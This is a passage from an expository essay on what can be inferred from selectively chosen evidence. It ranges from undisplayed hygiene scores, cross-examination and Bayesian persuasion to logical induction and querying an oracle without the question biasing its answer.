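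They must also be sure that the restaurant has a certificate to show. Suppose inspectors have visited only half of the restaurants. Of every 100, 50 have no certificate and an average score of 3. Another 20 have a certificate with a 1 or a 2, which they can hide by leaving their windows bare like the 50. A bare window is then worth $2.57, a little less than the overall average. Restaurants with a 3 or more still display their certificates, but those with a 2 do better by hiding theirs.

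### The question she doesn't ask

Cross-examination is a kind of disclosure. Finkelstein (2025) explains in *The Quest to Normalize Questments* that American lawyers may ordinarily ask an opponent's witness leading questions, which are statements the witness must confirm or deny. Finkelstein recommends dropping even the words "isn't it true that" and asking "The truck ran the red light?" in a rising tone. Each question should establish one new fact. A cross-examination in this style feels more like a speech by the lawyer than testimony by the witness.

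Under a traditional rule, lawyers should ask a witness only questions whose answers they already know. Suppose a witness says he saw the defendant from across a street. Jurors know he owns glasses and think there is a 0.3 probability that he wasn't wearing them. The defence lawyer will ask about his glasses if she knows he wasn't wearing them, and otherwise she won't.

If the jurors are certain that she knows, they can infer from her failure to ask that he was wearing his glasses, by the unravelling argument. If the probability that she knows is 0.8, her silence lowers the probability that he wasn't wearing them from 0.3 to 0.08, but if it is 0.2, her silence lowers that probability only to 0.26. She may also have avoided the question because the judge had excluded the subject, or because she thought it would look petty. The more likely such reasons are, the weaker her silence is as evidence.

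The prosecutor can ask questions too, and he would like the jury to hear that the witness was wearing his glasses, if that's true. Suppose each lawyer knows the answer with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and neither asks. If the witness wasn't wearing his glasses, the defence lawyer must not have known. If he was, the prosecutor must not have known. Either lawyer's not knowing has a probability of 0.2, so the likelihood ratio is one and the jurors should go back to their prior of 0.3.

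According to Yudkowsky, courts rely on the theory that it is easier to find two biased people than one unbiased one. If there are exactly two sides, then for each piece of evidence, one side has a motive to present it. He thinks this works less well outside court, where a question may have many sides and nobody may be arguing for the right answer.

All this concerns what the jurors could reasonably infer, which may be more than a judge would let them use.

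### A limit on manipulation

A questioner can choose any selection rule, but if Bob knows the rule, she can't raise his probability on average. Suppose a claim E has a prior of 0.3, and Alice asks about it with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Of 1,000 such claims, 300 are true and 700 are false.

| | E true | E false | Total | P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks | 150 | 70 | 220 | 0.68 |
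| Alice doesn't ask | 150 | 630 | 780 | 0.19 |
| All claims | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 0.30 |

Her question raises Bob's probability to about 0.68 and her silence lowers it to about 0.19. She asks 22 percent of the time, so his average is 0.22 × 0.68 + 0.78 × 0.19, or 0.3. The same is true of every rule, because

P(asked) × P(E | asked) + P(not asked) × P(E | not asked) = P(E and asked) + P(E and not asked) = P(E)

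If a questioner wants her questions to be more convincing, she has to ask about false claims less often, or accept that her silence about a claim will count more heavily against it.

The limit protects Bob only if he notices when she doesn't ask. Suppose he responds correctly to her questions but stays at 0.3 when she says nothing. His average probability is then 0.22 × 0.68 + 0.78 × 0.3, or about 0.38, so she raises it by about 8 points.

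The limit also restricts how often she can make him confident. With a prior of 0.3, she can bring him to 0.9 or higher at most a third of the time, since 1/3 × 0.9 is already 0.3. She can bring him to 0.5 or higher at most 60 percent of the time.

### What a persuader can still gain

A limit on Bob's average belief doesn't limit how often he does what she wants. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, including "what questions to ask an expert witness", but the law requires him to report the full result.

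The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 percent if the investigation always finds the truth. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing a less informative investigation. Suppose the culprit left blood at the scene, and three people in seven share his blood group. The prosecutor could ask the expert for a DNA comparison, which would settle the matter, but he asks only whether the defendant's blood group matches.

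Of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty match, and so do 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge hears that there is a match, her probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that only 30 percent are guilty. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the chances are equal. A slightly rarer blood group would make her do so without this assumption.)

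The prosecutor hasn't deceived her, because she knows how common the blood group is and why he chose the test. Her average probability of guilt is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.3. He gains because her decision changes abruptly at 0.5. When there is no match, her probability drops from 0.3 to zero, but he loses nothing because she would have acquitted anyway. If his reward rose in proportion to her probability of guilt, no test could raise his average reward.

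The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she is still right in 70, correctly convicting 30 people and acquitting 40. She would do better if she committed to convicting only when the probability of guilt was 0.9 or more. The prosecutor's best option would then be a test that wrongly implicates 1 in 21 innocent people, and the judge would convict about 33 people in 100, only 3 of them innocent.

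Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when a persuader can choose any investigation, rational updating requires only that the other person's beliefs afterward average to her prior. They also show that some investigation will benefit him whenever she wouldn't already do what he wants and a small change in belief wouldn't alter her decision. They apply this to lobbyists deciding which studies to fund and to sellers deciding whether to offer free trials.

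Unlike the cross-examiner, their prosecutor doesn't know the answer when he chooses the question. He knows no more about the defendant's guilt than the judge does, so his choice of test is not evidence about it. If he already knew who was guilty, the judge would wonder why he hadn't asked about the DNA, and his choice would count against him. And if he could hide a result he didn't like, she would have to treat a missing report much as customers treat a bare window. His advantage depends on committing to a test before he knows the answer and being unable to hide the result.

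### When a weak argument backfires

If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may think the defendant more likely to be innocent after hearing it than before. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. It can be sensible, even though the testimony favours guilt, if the juror expected the prosecutor to present his best evidence.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if he says "shorter". Both contestants can see all the sticks, and each may show the judge one.

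Suppose the lengths are whole numbers, all equally likely, and the contestant who wants "longer" shows a stick. The probability that the average is more than 5 inches is 0.47 before she shows it, and afterward depends on how she chose the stick.

| Stick she shows | P(longer), if she picked it at random | P(longer), if it is her longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 7 inches | 0.61 | 0.20 |
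| 8 inches | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 9 inches | 0.74 | 0.69 |

If she picked a 6-inch stick at random from her five, it is slight evidence that their average length is above 5 inches. If it is her longest, none of the other four can be longer than 6 inches, and the average is almost certainly below 5. Even an 8-inch stick, if it is her longest, is very slight evidence that the average is below 5.

Barnett and colleagues' model covers the cases in between. A contestant shows stick u with probability proportional to q(u)^β, where q(u) is the probability of "longer" that a naive judge would have after seeing it. If β is 0, she picks at random. The higher β is, the more likely she is to pick her longest stick. The judge uses the stick shown to infer how long the others are likely to be.

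The analysis covered 723 people, who first predicted which of five sticks each contestant would show and then played the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, this group gave an average judgment of 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. The other third expected something weaker, and their average was 50.1. The evidence therefore backfired only among people who had a reason to count it against the contestant, as the model predicts. Even they reacted much less than they should have if they were sure that she had shown her best stick.

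A rival explanation is that people count any evidence below some minimum strength as negative, whoever presents it. Barnett and colleagues' model fitted the judgments only slightly better. The difference between the two groups is stronger evidence for their model, since the rival explanation doesn't predict a difference. But the researchers didn't assign people to these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as effort. All the participants had also just imagined being a contestant, which may have encouraged them to think about selection.

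The number of arguments an advocate could have used matters as well as their quality. In an example from Gwern's essay *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), each argument for a claim has a numerical quality. Qualities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, centred on 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. An advocate presents her four best arguments, which have qualities of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

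If we ignore how she chose them, her four arguments support the claim with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Every argument she held back must have been worse than 1.07, which is more likely if the claim is false, so each one multiplies the ratio by about 0.74. Her case still supports the claim if she chose from six arguments, which gives a ratio of 1.29, but it counts against the claim if she chose from ten, which gives 0.40.

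Gwern uses this to defend people who become more confident in a belief after hearing an argument against it, which psychologists call the backfire effect. They may have expected a better argument. Gwern also cites a failed attempt to replicate the effect, so people may rarely react this way. The calculation is correct either way, but it assumes that the advocate can recognise a good argument. If she might have overlooked her best points, a weak case is weaker evidence against her position.

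### Do people discount enough?

According to the unravelling argument, people who hear nothing will assume the worst. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' predictions of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders whose predictions gave them reason to withhold information tended to withhold more.

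People could fail to discount because they can't work out what is missing or because they don't think about it at all. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated the average of the six. Each participant first saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

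Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers must be below 100, so they are 70 on average, and the best estimate is 110. A control group saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number, which gave them the same information without requiring them to infer it.

The first group's estimates were significantly more biased towards their initial guesses. For 60 percent of participants, the most common response was either to correct fully for the missing numbers or to ignore them completely.

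Enke found several signs that people hadn't thought of the missing numbers. In one version, the computer hid four numbers at random and told participants what the average of the hidden numbers would be. There was no selection to correct for, but many still averaged only the numbers they could see. In another, the visible numbers were harder to add up, and participants neglected the missing number more often, although it was always 70 for anyone who had guessed "above" and so no harder to work out. An on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut neglect by about half.

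This may explain why so many people in the Stick Contest did discount weak evidence. They saw only one stick, knew there were four others, and had just considered which one a contestant would show. A juror who has heard three days of testimony gets less help thinking about the questions nobody asked.

People also neglect selection when they learn from other people's investments. In experiments published in 2024, participants relied on past results without allowing for why those results were available, and became too optimistic about investing. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense because skilled investors turn down more of the bad projects, so the remaining results look better.

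An article on disclosure at VoxEU, an economic policy site, recommends that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence". Enke's reminder suggests that this help can be simple. A notice telling diners that every restaurant has a hygiene score might make some of them wonder why a restaurant hasn't posted its own, though requiring every restaurant to display its score would also inform diners who don't read notices.

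## Long sequences chosen by an opponent

The clever arguer eventually runs out of favourable signs, and Bob can then infer what she omitted. In mathematics, an opponent never runs out of true statements, so if Bob treats each one as evidence, she can raise and lower his beliefs for as long as she likes without lying.

Bob is uncertain about mathematics because he has not finished the calculation. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. As far as Yuan knows, nobody has the computing power to find it, so most people would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is not random.

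Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, since a true mathematical claim follows from anything. A claim must be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so Bob would have to be as sure of the digit as he is that 1 + 1 = 2. An obvious fix is to let Bob be uncertain about implications he hasn't yet seen proved and have him update on each proof by the odds rule, but an opponent can exploit this.

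### Pushing a conjecture up and down

Suppose Bob assigns probability 1/2 to a conjecture A. Carol finds a statement B that he also assigns probability 1/2 and considers independent of A, and she proves that A implies B. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which was one of four equally likely cases. A is true in one of the remaining three, so its probability falls to 1/3.

Carol can repeat this with new B's. Each proof halves the odds of A, so A's probability falls to 1/5, then 1/9, and reaches 1/1,025 after ten proofs in total. Proving "not-A implies B" doubles the odds instead. From 1/9, three such proofs bring A's probability back to 1/2, and three more raise it to 8/9.

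These proofs are easy for Carol because she picks B's she already knows are theorems. Anything implies a theorem, so for each one she can choose among true announcements.

| What Carol announces | Bob's probability for A afterwards |
|---|---|
| "B" | 1/2 |
| "A implies B" | 1/3 |
| "Not-A implies B" | 2/3 |

Bob's mistake is naive updating. Carol started from a theorem, B, and attached A to it, so she was equally likely to announce "A implies B" whether A was true or false, and Bob should have stayed at 1/2. His answer of 1/3 would be correct if Carol had picked B without knowing whether it was true and then reported whether "A implies B" held. In that case, she would be certain to report that it held if A was false, but would have only an even chance of doing so if A was true.

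If Bob later proves B for himself, his probability for A returns to 1/2, but by then Carol may have announced several more implications.

The limit on manipulation from the previous section doesn't protect him. Suppose he expects to learn whether "A implies B" is true. He assigns probability 3/4 to a proof, which would lower his probability for A to 1/3, and 1/4 to a refutation, which would raise it to 1. These average to 1/2, as they should, but Carol knows that the refutation will never come.

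The swings should make Bob suspicious. By the same limit, if his probability for a statement is 1/9, he should think the chance of it ever reaching 8/9 is at most 1/8. Ten such climbs should happen less than once in a billion times. But if Bob has probabilities only for mathematical statements, and none for how Carol chooses them, he has no better explanation for the swings.

Real mathematicians also lower their confidence in a statement when they learn that it has a strange consequence. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this incredible may come to doubt the axiom, perhaps reasonably. But an opponent who wanted to discredit the axiom could keep choosing strange consequences and never mention the others.

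### Why no computable reasoner is safe

By 2018 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, had shown that this weakness is very general. The simplest version of his result, with a proof due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes four assumptions about Bob:

1. A program can compute his probabilities.
2. His probabilities obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not".
3. He gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, a probability of zero.
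4. When he learns that a statement is a theorem, he conditions on that statement.

If Bob is unsure of A, Carol can choose a sequence of theorems that pushes his probability for A as low or as high as she likes.

To halve the odds of A, Carol needs a theorem B to which Bob gives a probability of at most 1/2 given A. If there were no such theorem, every theorem would have a conditional probability above 1/2, and every refutable statement (one whose negation is a theorem) would have one below 1/2. A program could then sort theorems from refutable statements by computing Bob's conditional probabilities and comparing them with 1/2.

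No program can output "yes" for every theorem, "no" for every refutable statement, and one or the other for everything else. Suppose one did. Gödel's methods let us write a statement G that is true exactly when the program outputs "no" for G. If the program outputs "no", a record of its run proves G, so it should have output "yes". If it outputs "yes", the record refutes G, so it should have output "no".

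So the theorem Carol needs always exists. She announces "A implies B", which at least halves the odds of A. She can then find another theorem and do it again. To raise the odds of A, she uses the same method against not-A.

Carol can still manipulate Bob if he updates on the fact that B is provable, and not just on B. Updating this way takes some account of where his information comes from, and Demski had hoped it might keep Bob safe. But for some statements that nobody will ever prove or refute, Carol can make Bob's probability swing between values near 0 and near 1 forever.

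Bob will end up believing A if somebody eventually proves it, but until then Carol can keep him almost certain that it is false. To do this, she needs to know his probabilities and find theorems he doubts. Demski thought it unlikely that Bob would be safe even if he had more computing power than Carol.

The problem may arise without Carol. Demski worried more that mathematicians could mislead themselves through the order in which they look for proofs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for reasoners smaller than the world they reason about, traces the trouble to Bob's starting probabilities. No computable set of probabilities can agree with everything that a rich mathematical theory implies, so none of the possibilities Bob considers is quite correct. As he conditions on more proofs, his beliefs can oscillate wildly instead of settling down.

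### Treating the announcements as random draws

In *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), Demski presents a remedy found by Sam Eisenstat. It gives Bob a model of how announcements arise, and he updates on the fact that this statement came next. The model works as follows:

1. Give every statement a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw a statement at random according to these weights.
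3. Keep drawing, but throw back any statement that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. A program can check this in finite time, though it may miss deeper contradictions.
4. Take the probability of a statement to be the chance that it turns up somewhere in the sequence.
5. When someone proves a statement, update on the event that it was the next draw.

The first four steps were close to an earlier proposal by Demski. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which Bob hears things.

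Suppose A and not-A have weights of 0.1 each. The statement B₁ and its negation also have 0.1 each, B₂ and its negation have 0.05 each, and the weights continue to halve for later B's. The implications have weights too small to matter, and unrelated statements take up the rest. Carol announces "A implies B₁". Four draws are now relevant, and each is equally likely to come first:

- If A comes first, A is true.
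- If not-A comes first, A is false.
- If B₁ comes first, A and not-A are still equally likely.
- If not-B₁ comes first, A can no longer turn up.

The probability of A is therefore (1 + 0 + 1/2 + 0)/4, or 0.375. The table compares this with the result when Bob conditions on the content alone.

| Proofs of "A implies B" so far | P(A), conditioning on content | P(A), Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
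| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.27 |

With these weights, Carol can't push the probability of A below 0.27, no matter how many of these implications she proves. Each new B has a smaller weight than the last, so its negation is less likely to turn up before A does.

She might do better with other statements, but she can never push the probability of A below 0.1. As long as her announcements haven't ruled A out, the chance that A is drawn next is at least its weight. The same is true of not-A, so the probability of A can't rise above 0.9 either. The probability of any undecided statement has a lower and upper bound of this kind.

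Bob's beliefs also settle in the long run, even about statements that nobody ever decides. Either A or not-A will almost certainly turn up within some large but finite number of draws, and only a finite collection of other statements is likely to come before it. Eventually, Carol will have announced every relation among those statements that she ever will, and her later theorems will hardly affect Bob's belief about A. Demski also shows that Bob's final beliefs depend only on which statements Carol eventually announces, not on their order. If she eventually announces every theorem, her choice of order can mislead Bob for a while but can't change his final beliefs.

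### What the remedy costs

The floor protects only a few statements well. Since the weights add to 1, at most 100 statements can have a weight of 0.01 or higher. Carol may be able to drive the probability of almost any other statement below 1 percent, and the floor for a long, complicated statement may be too low to matter in practice.

Bob also never learns how Carol chooses. After a thousand announcements that all count against A, he still expects the next one to be a random draw. Eisenstat's prior includes a selection rule, as earlier sections recommend, but it is a single rule that no evidence can change.

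For the same reason, Bob learns too little from honest people. Suppose a colleague picks ten B's without knowing whether they are true, and then proves that A implies each of them. These results should lower the probability of A to about 1/1,025, but Eisenstat's prior leaves it at 0.27. Random draws fit poorly with the reasoning that leads many computer scientists to doubt that P = NP (roughly, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). They doubt it partly because so many of its consequences seem to be false.

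The prior also misses patterns that depend on more than how statements are built with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a program has printed a thousand statements and mathematicians have proved every one. Bob should become more confident in the next statement it prints, but Eisenstat's prior gives him no general way to learn from that record.

Appel (2018) tried to add this kind of learning in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*. The proposed method draws both programs and statements at random. Each program reads a list of statements and accepts or rejects it within a time limit, so it acts as a possible rule about what can be true. The method discards any program that rejects the announcements so far, and the remaining programs influence which statement comes next. This way, Bob could come to trust a program that has always been right.

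Appel soon found a problem. A rule may fit every announcement so far but later exclude both a statement and its negation, and the method then has to discard it. Bob can therefore become almost certain that a rule that has always held will eventually fail, even if it is a rule of logic.

### Demski's impossibility argument

In 2020 Demski argued that any attempt to make Bob much better at learning about a speaker will run into trouble. He considered a listener who hears a series of statements and updates on the fact that the speaker made them. The argument is that no such listener can meet all four of these conditions:

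1. *Rich hypotheses.* For any list of statements that a program could produce, he gives some probability to the speaker producing that list.
2. *Trust.* He is certain of a statement on the supposition that she asserts it. She may choose what to reveal, but she never says anything false.
3. *Minimal consistency.* His probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
4. *Computable beliefs.* A program can compute his probabilities.

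Suppose Bob meets the first three conditions, and Carol starts listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic in an order that some program would produce. Bob initially gives the hypothesis that she is following this order a probability of, say, one in a million. If each of her remarks has a probability of 1/2 on average under his other hypotheses, the odds of this hypothesis double with each remark. Its probability passes 1/2 after 20 remarks and reaches about 0.94 after 24.

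Bob is now 94 percent sure that Carol will eventually assert every theorem of arithmetic, and he believes whatever she asserts. He must therefore give every theorem a probability of at least 0.94 and, by minimal consistency, every refutable statement a probability of at most 0.06. Bob's beliefs aren't computable, because a program that computed them could sort theorems from refutable statements, which no program can do.

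Demski labels this a theorem or conjecture and gives a proof sketch. The result is surprising because Bob can easily predict what Carol will say. He can find her 500th remark by running the program until it has produced 500 statements. But to give a particular theorem the right probability, he has to know whether it will ever appear on her list, and a theorem that hasn't appeared after a million remarks may still appear later.

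A critic objected that the argument has little to do with selected evidence. Even with an honest speaker, the critic argued, the problem arises as soon as we expect Bob to know now everything an endless process will ever produce. Demski replied that the assumptions cause no difficulty separately, but agreed that it would be better to present the result as a limit on extending Eisenstat's prior. That prior meets the other three conditions by giving up rich hypotheses, and Appel was trying to recover some of what it gives up.

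### How much the argument rules out

The argument doesn't apply to an idealised Bayesian with unlimited computing power, since his beliefs need not be computable. But he would already know every theorem, so Carol couldn't influence him anyway by choosing which to announce. The argument matters for reasoners who can learn from a proof, including people.

Another reply, that Bob needn't trust anyone completely, is true but doesn't help much by itself. Suppose he gives any statement a probability of at least 0.9 conditional on Carol asserting it. If he is also 90 percent sure that she is listing the theorems of arithmetic, he must give each theorem a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the argument still works. To avoid its conclusion, he has to trust some of her possible assertions much less than others. He might reasonably doubt her more when she says something he finds hard to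 believe, but then he has to judge each statement for himself and can't just rely on her record.

The argument also needs a speaker who plans to assert an endless list of statements, such as every theorem of arithmetic, and Bob will rarely meet one. Nothing here shows that he can't reason correctly about a speaker with 50 things to say, though doing so may still be very hard. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to Demski, describes a more practical case in which two camps of news sources each try to win the reader over. Some sources in each camp are reliable, but the reader doesn't know which. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable.

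Bob should consider the reliability of all the sources together, but if each is either reliable or not, 40 sources give about a trillion combinations. He will probably take a shortcut, such as deciding whether to trust each source as he reads it. The camp he reads first may then determine which camp he believes, although exact updating on the same reports would give the same result in any order.

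### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat Bob's probabilities as betting quotients, the prices at which anyone can buy or sell shares that pay a dollar if a statement is true. They don't ask him to condition on proofs.

A trader exploits the market if the most it could lose stays within some limit while the most it could gain grows without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices that no efficient trading program can exploit, where "efficient" means that the program's running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable sequence of proofs, some program can compute such prices.

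In a comment below Yuan's article, Oscar Cunningham outlines how the program works. It combines all the efficient traders into one giant trader and looks for prices at which that trader neither buys nor sells. Such prices always exist if traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, a trader can't buy heavily at 59 cents and sell heavily at 61 without trading less at the prices in between.

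This stops Carol from making Bob's beliefs swing forever. Suppose the price of A kept falling below 1/3 and rising above 2/3. A simple trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 33 cents per swing and never owning more than one share. That would exploit the market, which no efficient trader can do, so the price must settle down, whatever computable order the proofs come in.

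Carol also can't force the price of an undecided statement to 0 in the limit. If she could, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. The trader would spend no more than a dollar in total but collect an unlimited number of shares, which might still pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final price has a floor, which is higher for statements with short descriptions. This floor resembles the one in Eisenstat's prior.

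A logical inductor can learn patterns too. If an efficient program produces a series of theorems, the prices of those theorems approach a dollar, often long before anyone has proved them. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying each one as it came up. Similarly, the price of "this digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents for later and later digits, if those digits are hard to predict.

This avoids Demski's argument because the prices don't have to be perfectly consistent on any particular day. Bob can learn to trust each remark as Carol makes it without already believing every theorem she will ever assert. *Embedded Agency* describes the approach as weakening the Dutch book argument. Someone who has worked out more mathematics than Bob can always find bets that are certain to lose him money, much as Carol could after looking at the coin. Logical induction protects him only against traders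 who find their bets quickly, and only from unlimited losses.

The protection may come too late to be useful. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if you set every price to zero on day 23 and change nothing else. They have only poor bounds on how long the prices take to become sensible, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". If Bob has to bet on A tomorrow, logical induction guarantees nothing about his probability for A, whereas Eisenstat's prior guarantees that Carol hasn't pushed it below A's weight.

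## Asking an oracle without influencing its answer

So far, Bob has had to work out what he can infer from Alice's question. Alice, however, may want to know what he thought before her question made him wonder why she was asking.

Suppose a doctor sees an unusual rash and asks an oracle how likely her patient is to have a certain rare disease. One patient in 1,000 has it, and the rash is 50 times as common among those who do. If doctors ask about this disease whenever they see the rash and never otherwise, the oracle can infer the rash from the question and report 4.8 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The higher figure is right for this patient, but if the doctor takes it for the rate among all patients and then adjusts for the rash herself, she will count the rash twice and arrive at 71 percent.

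*The Observer Effect for belief measurement*, the online post that the lottery case comes from, describes the general problem. If someone asks such an oracle about a claim E, it reports P(E | E is queried), the probability of E given that someone asked about it, rather than P(E).

### Ten tickets and one winner

Suppose ten people hold one ticket each, and exactly one ticket wins. The winner always asks the oracle whether his ticket won, and each loser asks with probability 0.1. Over 100 such lotteries, all 100 winners ask, and so do about 90 of the 900 losers. If Alice asks about her ticket, the oracle should therefore report a 100/190, or about 0.53, probability that it won, although her prior was 0.1.

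If each of the ten holders asked a fresh copy of the oracle about their own ticket, every copy would report 0.53, and the ten answers would sum to about 5.3. Each copy's own probabilities would still be consistent. Alice's copy, for example, gives her ticket 0.53 and the other nine about 0.05 each, which sum to 1. Probabilities for mutually exclusive claims have to sum to 1 only if they rest on the same evidence, and the copies have different evidence because each was asked a different question.

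A single oracle with a memory does somewhat better. If all ten holders ask it in turn, and it infers nothing from who hasn't asked yet, its answer to the k-th holder is 1/(1 + 0.9k). It tells the first holder 0.53, the second 0.36, the third 0.27 and the tenth 0.10. By the tenth answer, everyone has asked, so asking no longer distinguishes the winner. The ten answers still sum to about 2.2.

Dividing each answer by the total doesn't repair them, because the first holder would still get 0.24 and the last 0.05. The post considers averaging the answers over every possible order of asking, but ten tickets have more than 3.6 million orders. (Ten orders would be enough here, if each put every ticket in a different position, and a random sample of orders would do in general.)

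Erasing the oracle's memory before each question makes all ten answers 0.53, and dividing each by their total then gives the correct 0.1. But as the post points out, this works only when the question is equally strong evidence for every ticket. Suppose the holder of ticket 1 asks about everything, whether he wins or loses. The oracle reports 0.1 for his ticket and 0.53 for each of the others, and dividing by the total gives 0.02 for his ticket and 0.11 for each of the others.

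Alice could also reverse the update herself. If she knows the oracle treats a winner as ten times as likely to ask, she can convert 0.53 into odds of 10 to 9, divide by 10 and get back to 1 to 9. To do this, she needs to know the likelihood ratio the oracle uses, which may differ from the one that correctly describes her.

### Asking for the earlier probability

The simplest remedy is to ask, "What was the probability that I'd won, before I asked you?" According to the post, this is a version of telling the oracle that you are only probing it and that it shouldn't update. The post's objection is that the oracle would still update somewhat if people also add those words when they have a particular reason to ask.

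The objection is right about the added words. They are part of the question, so their effect depends on how often winners and losers use them. If every loser who asks adds them but only half of the winners who ask do, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 5 and the answer from 0.53 to 0.36. If both groups add them equally often, the answer doesn't change.

But someone who asks for an earlier probability is asking for a different number from the current one. Bob can say "one in a million, before you asked" while wondering whether Alice won. Likewise, an oracle that records its earlier probabilities can report them, and Alice's question doesn't change the record.

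The remedy is less reliable if the oracle keeps no record and calculates a probability only when someone asks. It then has to leave the question out of the calculation, and its training may discourage that. Suppose its designers train it with a squared penalty based on whether the person asking won. On questions like Alice's, an answer of 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.43, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 0.53, so training will favour 0.53 however Alice words her question. The designers could instead train it to answer "before I asked" questions using tickets drawn at random, for which 0.1 has the lowest average penalty.

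### Decoys and fixed lists

A commenter on the post suggests hiding the real question among a thousand random ones. If the oracle can't tell them apart, it should give any particular question a probability of 0.999 of being a decoy, which is no evidence about the ticket. Its answer is then

0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.53 = 0.1004

| Share of questions that are decoys | Questions sent for each real one | Answer for one ticket | Sum over ten tickets |
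|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.526 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.143 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.104 | 1.04 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.1004 | 1.004 |

The post's author couldn't find an obvious way for this to fail, but thought it required a lot of questions, since a full set of probabilities would take 1,000 for every hypothesis. Fewer are enough if the decoys are about the same ten tickets, because a single batch then asks about each ticket roughly 100 times, and the answers to the decoys are as good as the answer to the real question.

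The remaining error is at most the share of real questions, here 0.001. That is tiny compared with 0.1 but not tiny compared with a very small prior. In the million-ticket lottery, where a winner was 500 times as likely to ask, the same share of decoys would still leave the answer about 50 percent too high.

Decoys also have to resemble the real question. If a patient sends 999 questions about the populations of towns and one about a lump in her neck, the real one is easy to identify. The post makes a related point, that an extremely smart oracle might predict what the questioner wants to know. An oracle with access to the patient's medical appointments could do this without being especially smart.

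Alice can remove the update entirely if she fixes her list of questions before she learns anything about the draw. Suppose she asks about all ten tickets after every lottery. She will then ask about ticket 4 whether or not it won, so the likelihood ratio is one and the oracle should report 0.1 for each ticket. This takes 10 questions instead of 1,000, and the answers sum to exactly 1. The oracle must be told about her rule, just as the students who heard the interviewer's leading questions had to be told about the fishbowl.

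A fixed list is less practical when she might want to know many things. A hospital could ask about the same 200 diseases for every patient, but a doctor may notice a symptom that suggests a disease not on the list. The timing must be fixed too. If the hospital sends the list only for patients who look ill, the oracle will learn that this patient looks ill. Decoys work better for questions that nobody could have listed beforehand, as long as whoever generates the decoys can imagine such questions.

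### Working out the reply without asking

Another comment on the post proposes that Alice work out how the oracle would respond to her question and never ask it. The oracle could then assume that whenever it receives this question, the situation is hypothetical, so the question isn't evidence that she has checked her ticket. The commenter compares this to a variant of a well-known puzzle in which a predictor fills a transparent box with money depending on what you would do if you saw it empty. Someone who would choose correctly if the box were empty never sees it empty, and that hypothetical choice is why the predictor fills it.

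How well this works depends on how Alice finds out what the oracle would say. If she copies its program and runs the copy on her question, she has still asked the question. The copy will calculate 0.53 just as the original would, unless it can tell that the question is hypothetical. Even then, it might reason that she is more likely to simulate questions about winning tickets.

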